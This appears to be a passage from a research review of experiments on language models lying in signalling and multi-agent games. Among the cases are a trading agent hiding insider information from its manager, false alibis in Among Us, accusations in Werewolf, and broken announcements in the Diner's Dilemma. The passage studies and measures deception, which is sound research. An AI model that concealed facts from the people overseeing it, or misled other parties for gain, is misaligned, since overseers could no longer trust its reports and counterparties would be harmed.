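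It is less clear that the models were lying, because most messages were bare numbers and the instructions didn't say whether a number stood for the state or for a recommended action. Cai and Wang's senders had to write "The number I received is 7", which is a claim about the state. A model that sees 0.50 and sends "0.62" may be misreporting the state or recommending 0.62 as the action. The second reading might explain why the appeal to honesty had so little effect.

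### Whether the models could have been vaguer

In equilibrium, the sender would reveal only an interval. To find out whether the models could work out the right intervals, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. In a control test, they gave a number two too high. The table shows how often a model's message stated one of the true equilibrium's intervals. The rates are given as ranges across the four positive biases.

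| Model | Told the right number | Told the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

The control test gave models a number of intervals that no equilibrium has. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the hint specified four intervals, but the formula then gives the first one a length of −0.47. A model that calculated the intervals itself could detect the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes overrode the hint and stated the true interval. GPT-5.5 instead sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the right number might only mean that it can produce a set of intervals for any number it is given. The formula is also standard enough that it may have been in any of these models' training data.

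The hint raised the senders' loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because this hearer could undo an exaggeration but could not recover detail that a vague message left out. The models' failure to use intervals without a hint is a sign of neither poor strategy nor honesty, since the more informative report also had the higher payoff.

An error in the analysis nearly hid the models' ability to find the intervals. The original procedure took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line between it and the state. This worked for bare numbers, but when models began to send messages such as "Interval 7" and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", it placed 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated correct equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the procedure scored it as using only two intervals and conveying 0.17 of the information. When Hasani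 Balyani and colleagues decoded each type of message separately, the scores rose to six intervals and 0.54. They also found that their original method of counting intervals could not return more than two. The percentages in the table come directly from the message text, so neither error affects them.

### A hearer that already knows the sender's habits

Exaggeration gained the models nothing because the hearer was a procedure that had been trained on a sample of their messages. For each combination of model, bias and instructions, it learned from about 160 messages paired with the true states, then estimated the states behind the remaining messages. A hearer that meets a sender for the first time has no such record.

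The scout did better by adding b than by being honest, both against a credulous hearer and against one that subtracted the whole bias, as long as the hearer's correction stayed the same. This also holds if the hearer subtracts only a fraction f of the bias, since an honest sender then loses (1 + f)²b² and a sender that adds b loses f²b². With a bias of 0.12 and a hearer that subtracts half of it, the honest sender loses 0.0324 and the exaggerating sender loses 0.0036. The models' exaggeration could therefore benefit them against a hearer that discounts too little. A sender that knew f could do even better by adding (1 + f)b. The test can't show whether a model would learn to do this, because the senders got no feedback from the hearer. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also point out that it can't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

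### False outputs and lies told for gain

A penalty or a more sceptical hearer should reduce a model's false statements if the model makes them because they benefit it, but wouldn't make much difference if they are random errors. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a false output alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it will make the trade and deny it a quarter of the time. That looks like a cover-up, although nothing in the program connects the denial to the trade.

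Chance also affects a language model's output. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it often picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov put yes-or-no questions about an equipment log to Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models whose probabilities researchers can inspect. The usual settings ruled out the false answer in most cases. In the rest, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, including some where the model gave the true answer a higher probability.

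A model's later answer can also be false without contradicting anything it previously held. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options because they had never settled on one. When the instructions named the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. An experimenter testing a model for lying therefore needs to include the true state in the text the model reads before it answers, as the cheap-talk test did.

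### Whether the hearer's knowledge matters

A false answer can mislead only someone who doesn't already know the truth. Shkolnikov used this fact to look for a motive, in a scenario adapted from earlier work by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. Alpha, a trading program, receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Amy knows nothing about the origin of the trade in one version of the scenario and has already seen the tip in the other. The answer doesn't affect Alpha's gains in either version.

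The models' preference for the concealing answer was higher when Amy didn't know: by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. These averages combine very different results for two ways of asking:

| Form of the question | Concealing answer | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as "Did non-public information reach you?" | No | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negative, such as "Was the merger unknown to you?" | Yes | 8 points | 1 point |

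Part of the difference may come from the word "No". Suppose Amy's ignorance raises the preference for concealment by c points, and the new wording separately raises the preference for "No" by n points. The measured change would then be c + n for the positive question and c − n for the negative one. For Gemma, c is 33.5 and n is 25.5, while for Qwen they are 13 and 12. If this explanation is right, the averages correctly measure the effect on concealment, and the bias towards "No" is nearly as large. But the two effects may not be additive, and Shkolnikov warns against quoting the averages without the separate figures.

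The two versions also differ in how often they state the true answer to Amy's question. The sentence that describes her as informed repeats that Alpha heard about the merger before it was public. A model might answer truthfully more often in that version because it has just read the answer again, whatever it expects Amy to believe.

A follow-up experiment varied how complete Amy's record of the trade's origin was and whether she would read the report. In the first run, the models failed checks on whether they had registered these conditions. After Shkolnikov revised the test, they still failed the check for the condition in which Amy had a partial record. The follow-up therefore didn't establish that the models were responding to what Amy would come to believe.

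### Whether the models lie more when it pays

Another sign that a model lies for gain would be that it lies more often as the gain increases. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes such a test for messages about a model's own actions, including actions it has already taken. The test varies the rewards and the timing of the message to see whether false messages become more common when they would benefit the model.

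Shkolnikov tried the same idea with Alpha by making concealment either protect the gains from the trade or forfeit them. Some versions of the instructions also told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. With positive questions, that objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them, compared with 9 and 4 points for Qwen. If the models had pursued the objective consistently, it would have lowered their preference for concealment when concealment forfeited the gains. However, they did poorly on checks of whether they had registered which answer protected the gains, so these results don't show that they ignore payoffs.

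Giving the models the tactic itself did have a large effect. Shkolnikov told Alpha that its objective was to preserve the gains and that it would lose them if it named a non-public source. Adding an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Showing that a model will carry out a deceptive plan is therefore weak evidence that it would have come up with one.

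Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for a false statement that a system makes to mislead someone and achieve an objective, which is stricter than the definition of a lie used here. A hearer who acts on a false answer loses the same amount whatever caused it, but predicting how often the model will give false answers under a different penalty depends on the cause.

### Reports that the hearer can't check

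People sometimes take biased messages too literally and sometimes discount them too much. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) calls it an open question whether language models do the same. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by measuring how much weight models give to a report they can't verify.

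The experiment uses two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one of them and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate how reliable the participant is. If it estimates that the participant is right only 50% of the time, the report is no use for judging the urn.

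Suppose that 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, and the hearer starts from even odds. If the hearer completely trusts a report of a red chip, it raises the probability of the red urn to 0.80. If it considers the report 80% reliable, the probability rises to 0.68, and at 50% it stays at 0.50.

The table shows what the models did in 660 sessions each. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model did before answering.

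| Model | Gave the report no weight | Gave it some weight | Trusted it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 8% | 92% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 93% | 7% |
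| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 98% | 2% |

A tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, is not in the table because a safety system blocked 54% of its sessions before it could answer. Terra gave the report either full weight or none, although the best estimate was in between. Across all the models, hardly any estimates fell just above 0.5. None fell below it, so no model treated a report as evidence for its opposite.

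These figures give a rough idea of how a liar might fare in a game like Sutter's, where lying earns more than telling the truth if over half of hearers follow the message. If a model follows any message to which it gives some weight, and otherwise picks between the two options at random, Haiku would follow 64% of messages and Opus all of them. Lying would earn more than telling the truth against every model in the table. But the participant in the urn experiment made random errors and had no motive to lie. A model that knew the sender had a motive to lie might be much more suspicious.

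### When a hearer shuts a sender out

Arnold and colleagues mainly studied how a description of the participant affected the model's trust. When Luna reasoned at length, it gave no weight to 46% of reports from participants described as Black, compared with 9% for those described as white. When it did assess the participant, it trusted those described as Black slightly more (0.85 against 0.81). Participants described as Black received an average reliability of 0.69 across all sessions, compared with 0.78 for those described as white, although the reports were equally accurate. The gap varied between models, and Terra ignored participants described as white slightly more often than those described as Black.

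The Siberian jays that fled more readily in response to warnings from former group members were using information about who was likely to lie. The descriptions in the urn experiment contained no information about honesty, so a hearer that relies on them will ignore some honest senders and gain no protection from liars.

A warning made the model ignore more reports rather than discount them more carefully. Arnold and colleagues told Luna, at low effort, "Their reports are not always accurate." When it assessed a participant, its average estimate fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share of reports it ignored rose from 34% to 72% for Black-described participants and from 13% to 37% for white-described ones. By this measure, a warning would make liars less successful, but it would also make the model ignore more true reports.

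The models did better when they could learn from experience. In another version, the same participant made twelve reports, and the experimenters scored the model's trust after each one and revealed whether the report was true. Luna's average estimate, again at low effort, rose from 0.51 to 0.76. It followed a standard rule, which estimates reliability as

(true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2).

The estimate is 0.5 before any reports and moves towards the participant's actual record. Opus trusted the participant too much at first, then reduced its trust. When the experimenters scored Luna's trust but never revealed the truth, Luna ignored nearly every participant in the first round and kept its estimate at 0.5 throughout.

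This rule works well for a participant that makes random mistakes, but an enemy could exploit it by waiting for the right moment to lie. After eight true reports, the hearer puts the sender's reliability at 9/10. If the ninth report is a lie, the estimate falls only to 9/11, or 0.82. In Sobel's model of credibility, where a friend never lies, a single lie would expose the sender as an enemy.

To guard against such a sender, a hearer has to consider its motives as well as its record. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how models respond to persuasion, describes vigilance in people as monitoring both. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models trained to be helpful and harmless attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than people did, with lower ratings for self-interest and intent to harm. Readings of the models' internal states showed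 the same pattern, so the ratings were not merely polite. A hearer that underrates self-interest would discount a biased sender too little. This evidence is indirect, however, because a whistleblower is a very different case from a seller whose incentives are known.

### Payoffs against another model

An experimenter could measure the value of a lie directly by having one model describe the same state to another, truthfully in some runs and falsely in others, and comparing the sender's payoffs. No clear example of such a test has turned up.

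*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models against each other in MixTalk, a game set in recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knows several facts about a candidate, a claim or a car, and decides which to state, misstate or leave out. The hearer can check some of the sender's statements, within a limited budget, and then estimates the facts. It gains points for accurate estimates and loses points for each check. The sender gains points if the hearer overrates certain facts, but loses points for each statement it makes, and loses more if a fully reliable check contradicts one.

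The value of a lie depends on how many claims the buyer can check. In an example with invented payoffs, a false claim about a car earns the seller 4 if the buyer doesn't check it and loses the seller 12 if the buyer does. If the buyer can't check any claims, the seller gains 4. If the buyer can check one of five claims and picks it at random, the chance of finding the lie is 20%, and the seller's expected gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8. The expected gain falls to zero when the chance of a check reaches 25%, so the buyer can remove it by checking the claim most worth lying about at least that often and the others less often.

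Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments among five models and found that senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as it became easier or harder to check their claims. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as hearers, and a sender's success depended heavily on the hearer. Written advice drawn from the best play in earlier games made hearers harder to mislead.

The tournament scores average a sender's payoff over many exchanges, and a single message can combine true claims, false claims and omissions. A high score therefore shows that a model persuades well, but not how much of its success came from lying.

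## Language-model agents in group games

A lie told to a group reaches several hearers at once, and they can compare it with what others say. In hidden-role games, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. The hostile players therefore have a reason to lie about the world, including where they were, what they saw and who the other players are.

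### False alibis and vague answers

In the game Among Us, impostors try to kill the other players, called crewmates, without getting caught. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject every impostor. The impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. An impostor that has just killed someone in one room may claim to have been in another.

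Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games, each with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2 as players. Another model, Gemini, classified the players' statements in meetings. Of those it labeled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, or vague statements that mislead but are technically true. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and omissions 0.7%, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable.

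Only the falsehoods count as lies, and they may have been rare because the players seldom made factual claims. About 98% of all utterances were suggestions or instructions, such as a proposal to check a certain room, and only 1.7% of what impostors said asserted a fact. The count of equivocations is also uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, a player says it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened, which an innocent crewmate could say truthfully.

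Games with more ejections contained more deception, especially equivocation (correlation 0.57, versus 0.11 for falsehoods). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds three rounds of talk, so games with more ejections would contain more equivocation even if no player changed how it spoke. The correlation also doesn't show whether any particular false alibi changed a vote.

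No kind of deception reliably predicted which side won. Lying may still have helped, because win rates can hide its benefit. Suppose that 100 impostors come under suspicion and 100 do not. The unsuspected ones never lie and win 70% of their games. Half of the suspected ones lie and win 40%, while the other half don't lie and win 30%. Lying raises a suspected impostor's chance of winning by ten percentage points, yet liars win only 40% of their games, while impostors who don't lie win 57%.

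### When an accusation harms the accuser

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring how a message affects the hearer's beliefs. They used Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them. From 200 seven-player games between language models, they took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another of being on the wolf team.

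They then put 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the position of a surviving villager. Before each message, the model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly villager) to +3 (strongly wolf). Afterward, it reported how much its view of each had changed.

A wolf's accusation is often a lie, whereas a villager that accuses the wrong player has usually made a mistake. Averaged over all the models, a direct accusation by a wolf raised suspicion of the accused by 0.74 and lowered suspicion of the wolf by 0.34. When the wolf said only that it suspected a player, suspicion of that player rose less (0.30), but suspicion of the wolf fell by about as much (0.40).

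The result was different when a large model already distrusted the accuser. The table gives the average shifts in suspicion for models with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A positive number means an increase.

| Accuser | Model's earlier view of the accuser | Suspicion of the accused | Suspicion of the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Trusted | +1.00 | −0.43 |
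| Wolf | Neutral | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| Wolf | Distrusted | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Villager | Trusted | +0.96 | −0.43 |
| Villager | Neutral | +0.72 | −0.63 |
| Villager | Distrusted | +0.10 | +0.39 |

An accusation made a model more suspicious of the accuser only if the model already distrusted the accuser and had at least 10 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in models with 10 to 29 billion parameters than in the largest models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters became less suspicious even of accusers they already distrusted.

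The accuser's honesty had little effect on the harm. A distrusted villager that accused another player lost nearly as much standing as a distrusted wolf, and barely raised suspicion of that player. A trusted wolf was as persuasive as a trusted villager.

An accuser in a group usually faces some listeners who trust it and some who don't. If each listener reacts as the largest models did, a wolf's accusation raises average suspicion of the wolf when more than about 48% of listeners distrust it and the rest trust it. But a vote depends on whether the wolf or the player it accuses looks more suspicious. A trusting listener moves 1.43 points in the wolf's favour (1.00 + 0.43), and a distrusting one moves 0.59 points against it. By this measure, the accusation backfires only if more than about 71% of listeners already distrust the wolf.

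These shifts are measured from the model's belief just before the message, so they roughly show the effect of accusing rather than saying nothing. The models saw their own earlier ratings, which may have influenced the later ones. They also reported beliefs without casting votes, and the study left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Broken announcements over ten rounds

Repeated games provide the closest evidence on whether language models keep lying after others have seen the result. In these games, the agents lie about what they intend to do, not about the state of the environment. The experiment on contributions to a common project showed that people treat these two kinds of lie differently, so the rates below may not apply to lies about the environment.

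In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose an action. Afterwards, the agents saw what the others had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted each other.

In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive dish gets a diner 5 more in value but adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner gains 3.8 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if all five order it, each ends up with 2, compared with 3 if all order the cheap one.

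A diner that plans to order the expensive dish can say it will order the cheap one to encourage the others to spend less. The lie earns the liar 1.2 for each diner that switches to the cheap dish as a result.

In groups of only Claude Opus 4.6 agents, the agents broke 100% of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 90% to 100% in every round. The Claude agents became more honest about what they would order, but nearly all agents in both kinds of group kept ordering the expensive dish, so both kinds earned almost exactly 2 per agent throughout.

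Neither lying nor honesty gained these agents anything, so GPT-5.2's persistence in lying is not evidence that its lies worked, and higher earnings can't explain Claude's change. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models that became more honest may have been adapting to poor results, or merely following habits that depend on the wording of their instructions.

In a public-goods game, honesty came with higher earnings for one model but not the other. Each agent had 5 tokens and could contribute any number to a pool, which grew by half before the group shared it equally. Both models broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, while GPT-5.2's fell from 5.12 to 5.03. Since a group earns an average of 5 plus half its average contribution, Claude's agents were contributing about 2.1 tokens each by the end,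 while GPT-5.2's were contributing almost none and usually saying so in advance.

### The same rate of lying, different payoffs

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements and GPT-5.2 broke 96.7%, but Llama's groups earned 2.99 per agent and GPT-5.2's earned 2.00. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and Llama did the reverse. Llama's groups earned more because they ordered the cheap dish, not because of their false announcements, which gave the other diners no reason to economise.

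Llama's agents also gained almost nothing by lying in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group go. Each agent gets 10 if it goes and the bar is quiet, −5 if it goes and the bar is crowded, and 0 if it stays at home. Llama's agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. This announcement could keep others away, but that benefits an agent only if it then goes. Llama's groups earned 0.01 per agent. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four Llamas and had Claude announce first, Claude earned 7.40 per round and the Llamas earned 0.04.

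### Groups that mix models

In the Diner's Dilemma, how often each side ordered the cheap dish can also be calculated from the payoffs, because the difference between two diners' payoffs depends only on what they ordered. The first two payoff columns below come from the experiment, and the last two are calculated from them. In groups with a single minority agent, that agent announced first.

| Minority | Majority | Minority earned | Majority earned | Minority ordered cheap | Majority ordered cheap |
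|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama | 4 GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| 1 Llama | 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| 1 Claude | 4 GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 GPT | 4 Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 66% | 97% |
| 1 Claude | 4 Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 11% | 92% |
| 2 Llama | 3 GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 | 33% | 90% |

A single Llama agent among GPT or Claude agents did worse than the others from the first round through the tenth. Shi and colleagues think this is because Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while the other models treat announcements as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others.

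This explanation does not fit the group with four Claude agents well. Those agents made false announcements only 14% of the time, so they mostly warned Llama that they would order the expensive dish. Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds anyway. Its order matched another agent's announcement 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of its loss therefore seems to come from its willingness to order the cheap dish, not from believing lies. The GPT agents lied 79% of the time but gained less from Llama than the Claude agents did.

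When two Llamas played with three GPT agents, the advantage reversed. GPT-5.2, which always ordered the expensive dish in all-GPT groups, ordered the cheap one about nine times in ten. So the pairing of models alone doesn't determine which one exploits the other.

### Records of past declarations

The agents in these games could remember who had broken their word. Another way to expose liars is to give everyone a record of each agent's past truthfulness. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested this in a game with 20 copies of GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and military force, and a stronger agent could attack a neighbour and seize some of its industry. Production and military force used up a shared biosphere, and if it ran out, everyone lost.

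Each agent could declare whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. Bhandary and colleagues counted three kinds of lie:

- A bluff is a threat that the agent doesn't carry out.
- A diversion names one target before an attack on another.
- A backstab is an attack after a declaration of peace.

Records of past truthfulness barely changed the overall rate of lying. They reduced backstabs, but backstabs already made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. If most neighbours break about half their declarations, a record gives an agent little reason to trust one neighbour over another.

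The groups nevertheless did better with records. The share of games in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero, although the number of attacks barely changed. The table shows averages from the games in which agents could make declarations:

| Permission to lie | Records | Biosphere left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
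| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

Bhandary and colleagues say that records make lies less effective, but these figures describe whole groups, so they don't measure whether a bluff or diversion changed what a neighbour did or whether the liar gained by it. A group may preserve more of its biosphere for reasons unrelated to whether its members' lies worked.

Some broken declarations may not have been lies. An agent declared its attack a turn in advance, and by then the target might have built up defences or left the game. Without a record of the agent's private plans, a change of mind looks the same as a lie.

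The only false description of the environment came from the experimenters, who told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere when it could only slow its loss. In a separate test, the experimenters told some groups the true amount of biosphere left. The rate of lying stayed between 65% and 70%. When the biosphere started large, groups that knew the true amount preserved less of it than groups that didn't (57% versus 73%), perhaps because knowing how much was left made them feel safe.

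### Assigned roles and permission to lie

In the hidden-role games, some players would usually lose if they were completely honest. An impostor that admits to a killing, for example, gives the others a reason to eject it. Researchers can therefore use these games to compare ways of misleading others, but not to learn whether an agent that could succeed honestly would gain more by lying.

Prompts also affect how often agents lie. In the sustainability game, agents broke 44% of their declarations when the instructions didn't permit lying and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. The difference suggests that at least some broken declarations were deliberate, but it also means a single sentence in the instructions can account for much of the measured lying.

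Shi and colleagues didn't tell agents they could lie, but they did tell them to maximise their own outcome. They also asked agents to state their planned action and planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In the Diner's Dilemma, over 99% of the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke contradicted the models' own private plans. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study of single encounters, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the announcements, and nine models broke an average of 56.6% of them. That figure measures how often models break announcements they didn't choose, so it can't show how often they would choose to make a false one.

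The rules of a game can change what agents do without making them more honest. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a manager who could reward and punish players to a public-goods game. Qwen Plus contributed nothing without a manager. With one, it contributed in 56% to 76% of cases, but 13% to 33% of its promises were still false. When punishment was anonymous, most of the models tested made more false promises, including GPT-4o, whose rate rose from zero to 2.4%.
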